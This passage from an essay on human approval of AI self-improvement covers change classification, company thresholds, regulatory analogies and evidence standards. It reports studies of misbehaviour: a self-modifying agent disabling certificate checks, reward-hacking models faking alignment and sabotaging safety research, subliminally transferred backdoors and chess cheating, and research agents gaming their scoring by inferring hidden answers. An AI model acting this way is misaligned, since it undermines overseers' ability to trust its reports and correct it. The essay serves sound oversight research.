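Two of these changes edit a prompt, so a rule based on what is altered would treat them alike. Pu and colleagues instead classify the changes by function. They reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that also revise and reuse the procedure they use to change how they learn.

They also distinguish three kinds of claim about a change, each of which requires different evidence. A claim about a single update requires a comparison of the system before and after it. A claim about successors requires evidence that later versions inherit the change and that its benefits last. A claim about the improvement process requires a controlled comparison in which the old and new procedures each produce further updates under similar conditions. An approver who has seen only a higher score has evidence about the update but very little about successors or the improvement process.

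The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the part of the program that maintained the archive and chose which agents to modify. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension in which an agent can also edit the procedure that generates its modifications. Pu and colleagues report an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some of the benchmark tasks given to Hyperagents involved websites that had issued their own security certificates, which software normally rejects. The system responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after the researchers continued the self-modification process on a clean benchmark.

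That instruction was a short text that used almost no resources and changed no weights. A developer would have had a good chance of stopping it only with an approval rule that covered anything later versions inherit. This is a strong reason to require approval for changes of any size to the improvement process, including changes to the tests used to decide which updates to keep.

### Company thresholds and the researchers' doubts

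The leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for automated AI research, most of which refer to its pace. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of that would include an agent that performs as a superhuman research scientist, or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) stated in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

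*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, criticises the framework for not explaining how a superhuman research scientist differs from a system that is superhuman at some narrow research tasks. The objection is fair, because Claude is already far faster than people at Anthropic's speed-up test, but this doesn't show that it can run a research programme.

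Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set its threshold at the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 clarified this definition because readers could take it to mean either doubling the rate at which AI capabilities advance or doubling researchers' productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, but even half of that estimate would meet a threshold of doubled productivity, without showing that capabilities were advancing twice as fast. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research group GovAI, reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety roadmap.

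These thresholds determine when a company must increase its safeguards, but they do not identify which training changes or scaffolds need human approval. A company could make thousands of changes before its models reached any of the thresholds.

Many researchers doubt that anyone can define such a line well. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they were split on whether red lines were a good idea. One problem they raised was that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, becomes a poor measure of the danger it is supposed to represent. One participant, who works on forecasting, argued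 that making a red line more specific weakens its connection to the real worry, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate.

Timing was also a problem. A researcher who had worked at a frontier company thought that a line set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless. Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how far AI research has become automated. Only 25 of the 182 people invited accepted, so the sample was small and not random, and the exact proportions mean little. The conflict between precision and relevance is convincing regardless of how many people mentioned it, because it affects all four definitions above. Definitions based on what is altered or how much computing power it takes are easy to apply but have the loosest connection to danger.

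As a compromise, Fist and colleagues suggest identifying the research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. Someone would still have to decide which activities those are.

### How other fields sort changes

Regulators in other fields have faced the same problem, and they rarely rely on a single number. Operators of American nuclear plants make too many changes to equipment and procedures for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review them all. The commission's rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator make a change without prior approval unless the answer to any of eight questions is yes.

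In the version the commission adopted in 1999, four of the questions are about risks that the plant's safety analysis already covers. The operator must determine whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or the consequences of either. Two more questions are whether the change could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from any in the analysis. Another is whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. The last is whether the operator would depart from the evaluation method described in the safety analysis.

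The last question applies especially well to AI. A plant operator that changes how it calculates safety needs permission even if the plant itself is unchanged, because a new method could make an unsafe plant look safe. By the same reasoning, a new way of grading models proposed by an AI system should need approval even if no model changes.

The questions about new types of accident are also useful because they do not depend on a score. For the labelling proposal, a reviewer could ask whether training on step labels might produce a kind of failure that the developer's tests were not designed to find, such as persuasive but unsound reasoning. It clearly might, so the proposal would go to the approver even if the expected gain were only one point. However, a nuclear operator compares each change with a long written analysis of what can go wrong at its plant. AI developers have no equally complete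 account of how their models can fail, so "a new type of failure" is much vaguer for them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

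An AI developer could do the same for routine work. The approver might permit a system to retrain the step-labelling model on new mathematics problems every week, provided the model's accuracy on a hidden set of human-checked problems stayed above 95 per cent. Extending the labels to legal reasoning would need a new approval. Advance plans may be the only practical option for agents that change while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds and revises its own tools while solving a software problem. Requiring approval for every revision would defeat its purpose, but an approver could decide beforehand what kinds of tool it may build and whether it may keep them afterwards. However, such plans work only for changes that people can foresee, and automated research is attractive mainly because it produces ideas nobody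 expected.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change to an AI system counts as substantial if it is made after the system has gone on the market or into service, the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose.

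The European Commission added a numerical test for general-purpose models in guidelines published in July 2025. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's obligations if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test assigns responsibility for a model and was never meant to identify every important change. It would work very badly as a definition of improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its SWE-bench score without training any model, so its share of training compute would be zero.

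These schemes suggest a two-step rule. The developer would record every lasting change to weights, training data, scaffolds, tools and evaluation methods, because it is easy to establish what a change alters. It would then use a short list of questions about each change's effects to decide which changes go to the approver. A person, or a system independent of the proposing system, would have to answer these questions, since the proposing system could avoid review by answering no to all of them.

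### Many small changes

Any rule that exempts small changes allows a large change to happen in small steps. Suppose a developer requires approval for any change that shortens training by 5 per cent or more, and its AI systems keep finding improvements of 1 per cent, about the size of AlphaEvolve's. After 69 of them, training takes half as long (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5) without anyone having approved a change. Small improvements of this kind are becoming routine. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is now a core part of Google's infrastructure and is regularly used to optimise the design of its next AI chips.

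The steps can arise without any attempt to evade the rule, although a system that learned which proposals avoid review might well start dividing them up. Bodkin and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They define a contribution, the unit of work their audits examine, by its purpose and effect, so hundreds of code changes that serve one aim count as one contribution. This would prevent a developer from splitting up a single project, but it would not help with 69 unrelated improvements that happen to add up.

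A more general solution is to compare each new version with the last one a person approved, rather than the one just before it. The FDA took this approach in 2017 guidance on when a changed medical device needs a new application. A manufacturer can make a series of minor changes without applying, but each time it must compare the device with the version the agency most recently cleared. In the training example, the sixth improvement would bring the total saving to 5.9 per cent and trigger a review. The 69 improvements would lead to 11 reviews instead of none.

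Comparison with an approved baseline also helps when progress is uneven. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents. A reviewer who looked only at changes that raised the score would have skipped both, though later improvements built on them. Comparing with the baseline also makes gains easier to measure, because random error in a benchmark is much more likely to hide a gain of one point than a gain of thirty.

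The method has drawbacks. By the time the sixth change triggers a review, the first five are already in use, and other work may depend on them. The approver must examine all six together, since the last one may be harmless by itself. The developer must also test the whole system as its staff use it, with the current scaffold and run-time budget. Goemans and colleagues point out that many breakthroughs come from several kinds of gain at once, which separate totals for training speed, prompts and tools would not reveal.

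A subtler weakness is that the baseline moves with every approval. Eleven reviewers could each accept a saving of about 6 per cent as reasonable and together allow training time to fall by almost half. A second, fixed baseline would show the total change. The developer could require a fuller review whenever the total since, say, the start of the year passed 25 per cent, which in this example would happen at the 29th improvement.

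Nuclear regulation has another answer, in industry guidance that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed. An increase in the radiation dose that an accident could cause counts as minimal only if it uses no more than 10 per cent of the remaining margin below the regulatory limit. Each increase therefore leaves a smaller allowance for the next. After ten changes that each used the full allowance, about 35 per cent of the original margin would remain, and no number of further changes could use it all. An AI developer could copy this rule only for a quantity that has an agreed upper limit. Nobody has set one for the speed of AI research. The nearest equivalents are the companies' own thresholds, which are levels at which more safeguards apply, not upper limits.

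## Approving the training plan or the trained model

A developer can ask for approval before a training run starts or after it ends. Before the run, the approver has the training plan, which describes the data and its origin, the architecture, the reward, the computing power and the tests that will follow. The plan shows what the developer intends, and little is lost if the approver refuses it. After the run, the approver has the trained model, and people can observe its behaviour, at least on the tests they think to run.

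For the labelling proposal, an approver could see from the plan which model writes the step labels and how many of them people have checked. They would have to examine the trained model to find out whether it had learned to write persuasive but unsound steps. A plan's usefulness to an approver therefore depends on how well people can predict the trained model's behaviour from it.

### What a plan predicts

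The most predictable result of pretraining is the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as computing power grows, and researchers call this curve a scaling law. One common form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power and *E* is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. The developer estimates *E*, *a* and *b* from small runs. If *b* is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. OpenAI used such a curve to predict the final loss of GPT-4, its 2023 flagship, from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

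Average loss covers every kind of text, so a skill that matters in one passage in a million barely affects it. Developers can forecast some benchmark scores from smaller models, but these forecasts are less reliable than forecasts of average loss. On one reasoning test, earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Loss reveals even less about a model's dispositions, or what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model has to predict the words of both villains and honest people, and a low loss does not show which of them it will resemble after post-training. Dispositions may still be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before a narrow round of training could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. But several experiments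 have produced changes in disposition that few people would have foreseen from the training plan.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code. Each answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). A model trained on secure code did not do this. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

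The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after the experiment for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen beforehand, the rate was 6 per cent.

Training on bad code is one of several ways to make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers. Training on the incorrect answers from any field made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment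 than absurd ones, and a reviewer skimming the data would be less likely to notice them. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment.

Wang and colleagues think the cause is that a model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Training on bad advice strengthens a character who would give it, and the model also picks up that character's other habits. As evidence, they found a pattern of internal activity that they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

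Later studies found that the effect is far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 open models twice on insecure code, with a different random seed (which sets the chance elements of a run) each time. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a decline in alignment in all four of the large model families it covers, which fits a link with size. Yet in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a model with only seven billion weights gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), five of six small models trained on bad advice showed almost no broad misalignment, apparently because their training also included ordinary conversations.

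Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not the other. Some of that difference may be noise, but it suggests that the same training plan can produce models with different dispositions. If so, even a perfect review of the plan could not show which model the developer will get.

Misalignment caused by training can be easy to repair, or appear to be. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment a model had learned from insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7 per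 cent of its answers were misaligned.

Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations produced a similar result. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but to 22.3 per cent when told to format its answers as Python. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations also still gave some misaligned answers to code-like prompts.

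### Traits in harmless-looking data

A careful reviewer might find insecure code in a dataset, but might not detect subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" on those lists without telling it anything about owls, and it came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the researchers discard every answer containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators. A student trained on the numbers of a cat-loving teacher may still answer "Purrfect!" when asked about its favourite animal.

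The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that starts from the same weights has to change in a similar direction to imitate those numbers, so it acquires the preference too. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer depends mainly on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would have written something different.

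This explanation implies that, for a preference to pass between them, the teacher and student should share a base model, the pretrained network both were made from. In the original experiment, the preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, a model from another company. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from a model of another family that preferred cats named cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training.

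Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning can occur without a shared base model but is far more common and stronger with one. When the teacher and student started from the same small model, 97 per cent of students had a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control student, with a median increase of 0.8 percentage points.

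Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on, and that it usually faded when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when they trained all the weights, though only in a very small model.

Traits more worrying than a love of owls can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position on the board. They then trained students on the teacher's number sequences, along with its probabilities for up to 32 possible continuations at each point, which carry more information than the numbers alone. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent before this training. Another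 teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. It answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none with male names, though the student's training data contained no names and no French.

Reading a sample of the data would not protect an approver against this. The plan should also state which model produced the data and whether it shares a base with the model being trained. A new flagship that starts from random weights is probably at low risk from an older model's text. The risk is higher when a developer makes several versions of one pretrained model and trains one on another's output. This could happen in the labelling proposal if the labelling model also wrote worked solutions for its successor.

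### Misalignment from reward hacking

All these experiments used datasets that researchers had built to cause problems. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported misalignment from a more ordinary source. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although nobody had trained it to do these things.

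The most reliable remedy the researchers tried, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour did not spread to other situations. The usual explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to think of itself as a rule-breaker.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. It used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions would fail. Its measures of misalignment included whether the model would use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those with the changed instructions scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

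Other results are less reassuring. Jose and Stastny note that a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. *Conditional misalignment* found that prompts resembling the inoculation could bring the misalignment back in models trained on examples instead of with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues studied cheating on real programming tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment.

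Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the lesson in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model appeared to accept this, even in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The documents made the problem worse even though their message was much the same as that of the few words in the instructions that had prevented it. An approver comparing the two plans would have had little chance of predicting this.

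### The case for judging only the result

If training plans are a poor guide to a model's dispositions, an approver might do better to ignore them and study finished models. Tests of the finished model can catch a dangerous tendency whatever caused it. Developers also run many experiments whose models they never use, and reviewing every plan would leave less time for the few models that matter.

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a rule of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He compares frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block deployment of any model that posed unacceptable risks, but developers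 would not need permission to train one.

Under such a rule, a model can still do harm while the developer's staff use it before release. Requiring approval before any internal use would close most of this gap. It would not cover harm during training, when a model may have tools and network access, or theft of the weights, which becomes possible as soon as the developer saves them.

Money also makes a finished model hard to refuse. Rejecting one throws away months of computing and perhaps a lead over competitors, while rejecting a plan means more work for its designers. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An approver who has to impose a longer delay will face strong pressure to find the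 test results acceptable.

The third problem is that tests work best when the tester knows what to look for. A tester who knew that a fifth of the recipes were poisonous fish dishes would ask the model about fishing, but one who had only the finished model would probably ask the standard questions, see a misalignment rate of zero and approve the model. Audits can sometimes uncover hidden tendencies, but the training record makes the search much shorter. The record can also reveal accidents, such as the penalty that Google unintentionally applied to a model's written reasoning in 2026.

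Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that when 5 per cent of the training data was malicious, the toxic persona inside the model was already noticeably more active than before training, while behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. Detecting that change required a copy of the model from before training, which an approver who receives only the final weights would not have.

### Approval in two stages

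A developer can ask for approval twice, first to train a model under a particular plan and then to let people use the resulting model. For the first approval, the approver would examine where the data came from, whether the model could cheat the grader, how secure the weights are and what the model can reach during training. The developer would also write down its forecasts, including the expected loss and benchmark scores. For the second, the approver would test the model, examine every departure from the plan and compare the results with the forecasts, treating a surprisingly good score as a reason to investigate.

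In the earlier invented example, a reviewer caught 60 per cent of bad proposals, and 2.3 per cent of approvals were bad. Suppose a separate review of the plan is added before this one, and it catches 30 per cent of the bad proposals but also rejects 10 per cent of the good ones. If the two reviews make independent errors, the share of approvals that are bad falls to 1.8 per cent. If knowing the plan also raises the second reviewer's catch rate from 60 to 75 per cent, the share falls to 1.1 per cent. In this example, the plan review helps at least as much by improving the later tests as by stopping bad plans.

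Some problems are easiest to catch during the training run. In engineering, a hold point is a stage beyond which work cannot continue without an inspector's approval. Schreiber and Goldstein's results show why an AI developer might want one. By step 8 of 40, one run of the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93 per cent of the skill it was being taught and showed no significant misalignment, but further training made it misaligned. Across the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping at the last safe checkpoint would have preserved an average of 93 per cent of the skill.

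That checkpoint came as early as step 8 in some runs and as late as step 36 in another. For one model it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A single inspection halfway through would therefore have come too late in several runs. A better design would test every checkpoint automatically and stop the run if a result crossed a limit in the approved plan, or if anything changed in the data or the reward. The run would resume only with a person's permission.

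Hold points cost money if they leave computers idle, though perhaps less than developers fear. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other work. The larger problem is that automatic tests at each checkpoint will miss whatever the final tests would miss, including misalignment that appears only in an open-ended search.

### Reactors and aircraft

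Nuclear regulators have long approved reactors in two stages. Under the traditional American system, a company first obtains a construction permit, which can rest on a preliminary design, and later applies for an operating licence. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission permitted construction of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, even though its safety advisers doubted that they had enough information. Labour unions challenged the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961, partly because the commission would have to make a full safety finding before the reactor could operate.

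Justice William Douglas dissented, warning that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The reactor suffered a partial meltdown in 1966, although this does not prove that the investment influenced the regulators. His warning also applies to AI. Requiring a second approval for the trained model offers little protection if reviewers approve every training plan on the assumption that someone will check the model later.

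In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced an alternative, a combined licence for construction and operation. The company submits a much more complete design, and the licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before it can load fuel. An AI developer could likewise set the pass marks for a model in its training plan, before anyone has spent money on the run. But a reactor's designers can predict the result much better than an AI developer can, so the approver of a trained model would need the right to add tests if training produces something unexpected.

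Aviation regulators approve a design separately from each aircraft built to it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a type certificate to a design after analysis and test flights. Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, but for that the manufacturer mainly has to show that the aircraft matches the approved design and is in a safe condition. The manufacturer doesn't repeat the whole test programme for each aircraft, because aircraft built to the same design fly in almost the same way.

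Training runs that follow the same plan are less uniform than aircraft built to the same design, as the differences between runs with different random seeds suggest. Approving a plan that once produced a safe model therefore gives less assurance than certifying an aircraft design, and each new run needs its own tests. Copies of a trained model have identical weights, so they are more alike than any two aircraft. Approving the weights once can cover a thousand copies, provided that the scaffold and the uses stay within what the approver considered.

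### A human gate after automatic training

When training poses little danger, a developer might reasonably leave out the first approval. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) describes such a design for Tantular Cyber, a program that looks for security flaws in code. Conventional scanners determine what the program reports, and a small language model on the user's computer only explains the findings in Indonesian. The first four of the six stages in the improvement process would run automatically in an isolated environment, but no new model could reach users without human approval.

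The design divides the work among four roles with separate access rights. A proposer, which can be an AI system, suggests changes but never sees the final test questions. An operator runs the approved jobs, and an independent evaluator controls the test questions and the grading. A review board then decides whether to release the new version, offer it as an option or reject it. The new version must pass several fixed checks before the board considers any gain in quality. For example, it must not leak planted secrets, and the scanners' findings must stay identical. The evaluator sets the remaining thresholds before any new version runs.

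Ghifiardi and Rachman have not yet run the process, so it offers no evidence about how well the board would judge. Their preparatory tests did reveal two problems that could mislead an approver. In one test, a shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of explanations grounded in the evidence from 56 to 72 per cent, partly because the calculation excluded eight of 80 explanations that cited nothing. Counting those eight as failures reduced the figure to 65 per cent. In another test, the software serving the models replaced two of the model files partway through without anyone asking it to. An approver needs proof that the weights tested are the weights that will be used, and Ghifiardi and Rachman now plan to record a digital fingerprint of the model with every response.

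Automatic training is a sensible risk here because the model is small, isolated and unable to alter the scanners' findings. A frontier model that works on its developer's own research systems meets none of these conditions.

### Blocking a run before it starts

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) extends Amodei's earlier proposals from deployment to training. It outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Under this plan, the government could block risky training as well as the release of a dangerous model.

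The evidence on training suggests that some grounds for blocking a run are much stronger than others. A regulator can establish in advance that a company's security is too weak for the model it expects to produce, or that its graders are easy to cheat. A prediction that the model will be deceptive would be far harder to defend. Anthropic's recent decision to postpone pretraining of its next model rested on the stronger kind of grounds. Lotz reports that the company delayed it by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve its alignment work.

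Amodei also proposes a wait between training a much stronger model and using it to build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a proposed legal period of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and now thinks Amodei's approach would slow AI development much less than he had earlier suggested.

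A two-week wait would at least give staff time to test a model before it influences its successor. But the wait covers only research meant to improve the capabilities of future models, so employees could use the new model for other work immediately. The wait also ends automatically, so unless someone has to give permission on the fifteenth day, the research can go ahead as long as nobody objects.

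## Establishing the capability gain

The labelling proposal reports that a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 61 to 66 per cent. An approver who treats this as a reason to change the flagship model assumes that the score really rose, that the step labels caused the rise, and that the flagship will improve too. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. For example, labels that help a small model may do nothing for a large one. The approver also needs to know what else the new model can do, which the proposal may not mention.

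### The automated weak-to-strong researcher

Anthropic's April 2026 project on weak supervision shows how one of these claims can be true while another is false. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to train models that know more than their trainers. A weak model, the teacher, labels some data, and a stronger model learns from the labels.

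The measure of success is "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which the research group EleutherAI writes as

PGR = (*student* − *weak*) / (*ceiling* − *weak*)

where *weak* is the teacher's score, *student* is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and *ceiling* is the strong model's score after learning from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 70 has a PGR of 0.5. Because PGR is a ratio, a high value can go with a small gain. A PGR of 0.97 means 19.4 points if the gap is 20 points wide, but only about two if the gap is two.

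The teacher was a model with half a billion weights and the student had four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, each in an isolated environment with a vague starting direction. They came up with methods, trained models, sent predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and shared code and findings with each other. After 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

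The comparison with the researchers was somewhat uneven. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. People also chose the agents' starting directions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without separate directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the researchers' score.

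Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, and the code score was still about double the human result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

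A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the agents' "most effective", but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. The trial therefore did not test whether the method that scored 0.97 would work in production. The method it used estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and trains on those estimates. On the production data, Sonnet's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

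The agents also took shortcuts. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others inferred some of the hidden answers from changes in their scores, or trained with many random seeds and built on the luckiest result. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to cheat on but did not predict any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

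Anthropic disqualified entries that it caught gaming the tasks, but it could not disqualify any that went unnoticed. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test set worked as a validation set, which researchers use to choose between ideas. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours. The winning method's score of 0.97 was therefore measured on the same data used to select that method. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence of what the method can do.

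### The best of many ideas

Using the same measurements to choose a winner and report its score causes selection bias, even if nobody cheats. Suppose an AI system tries 100 ideas whose true gain is zero, and each measured gain has normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring idea will look about 0.75 points better than the old method (2.5 × 0.3). The figure would be 0.46 points with ten ideas and 0.97 with 1,000.

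The gain of 0.5 points on Sonnet 4 came from the best configuration that Wen and colleagues tried, so selection may have inflated that figure too. The labelling proposal has the same problem if the system tried forty schemes and reported the best one. If chance variation in each benchmark score has a standard deviation of two points, the best of forty worthless schemes will look about 4.3 points better on average, which is most of the reported five-point gain. An approver can't interpret that gain without knowing how many schemes the system tried.

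Selection exaggerates real gains as well. Suppose the true gains of the 100 ideas also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The winner will then appear about 1.06 points better, and on average only half of that gain will be real.

Optimising hard for a score makes the bias worse. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes Claude-based research agents told to maximise their validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10 per cent better than the score on data the agents had not seen. The paper also cites earlier studies in which gains on benchmarks that researchers had reused for years mostly carried over to new questions. A large gap is therefore not inevitable, and depends partly on how the search is run.

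The standard remedy is to test the winner once on fresh data that played no part in choosing it. The expected gain from a worthless idea is then zero. One measurement could still be off by 0.3 points, but the average of nine independent ones would typically be off by 0.1. The repeats should include new training runs with different seeds, since retesting the same weights cannot show whether a second run would produce the same gain. The data is no longer fresh once the proposing system uses the result to revise its idea.

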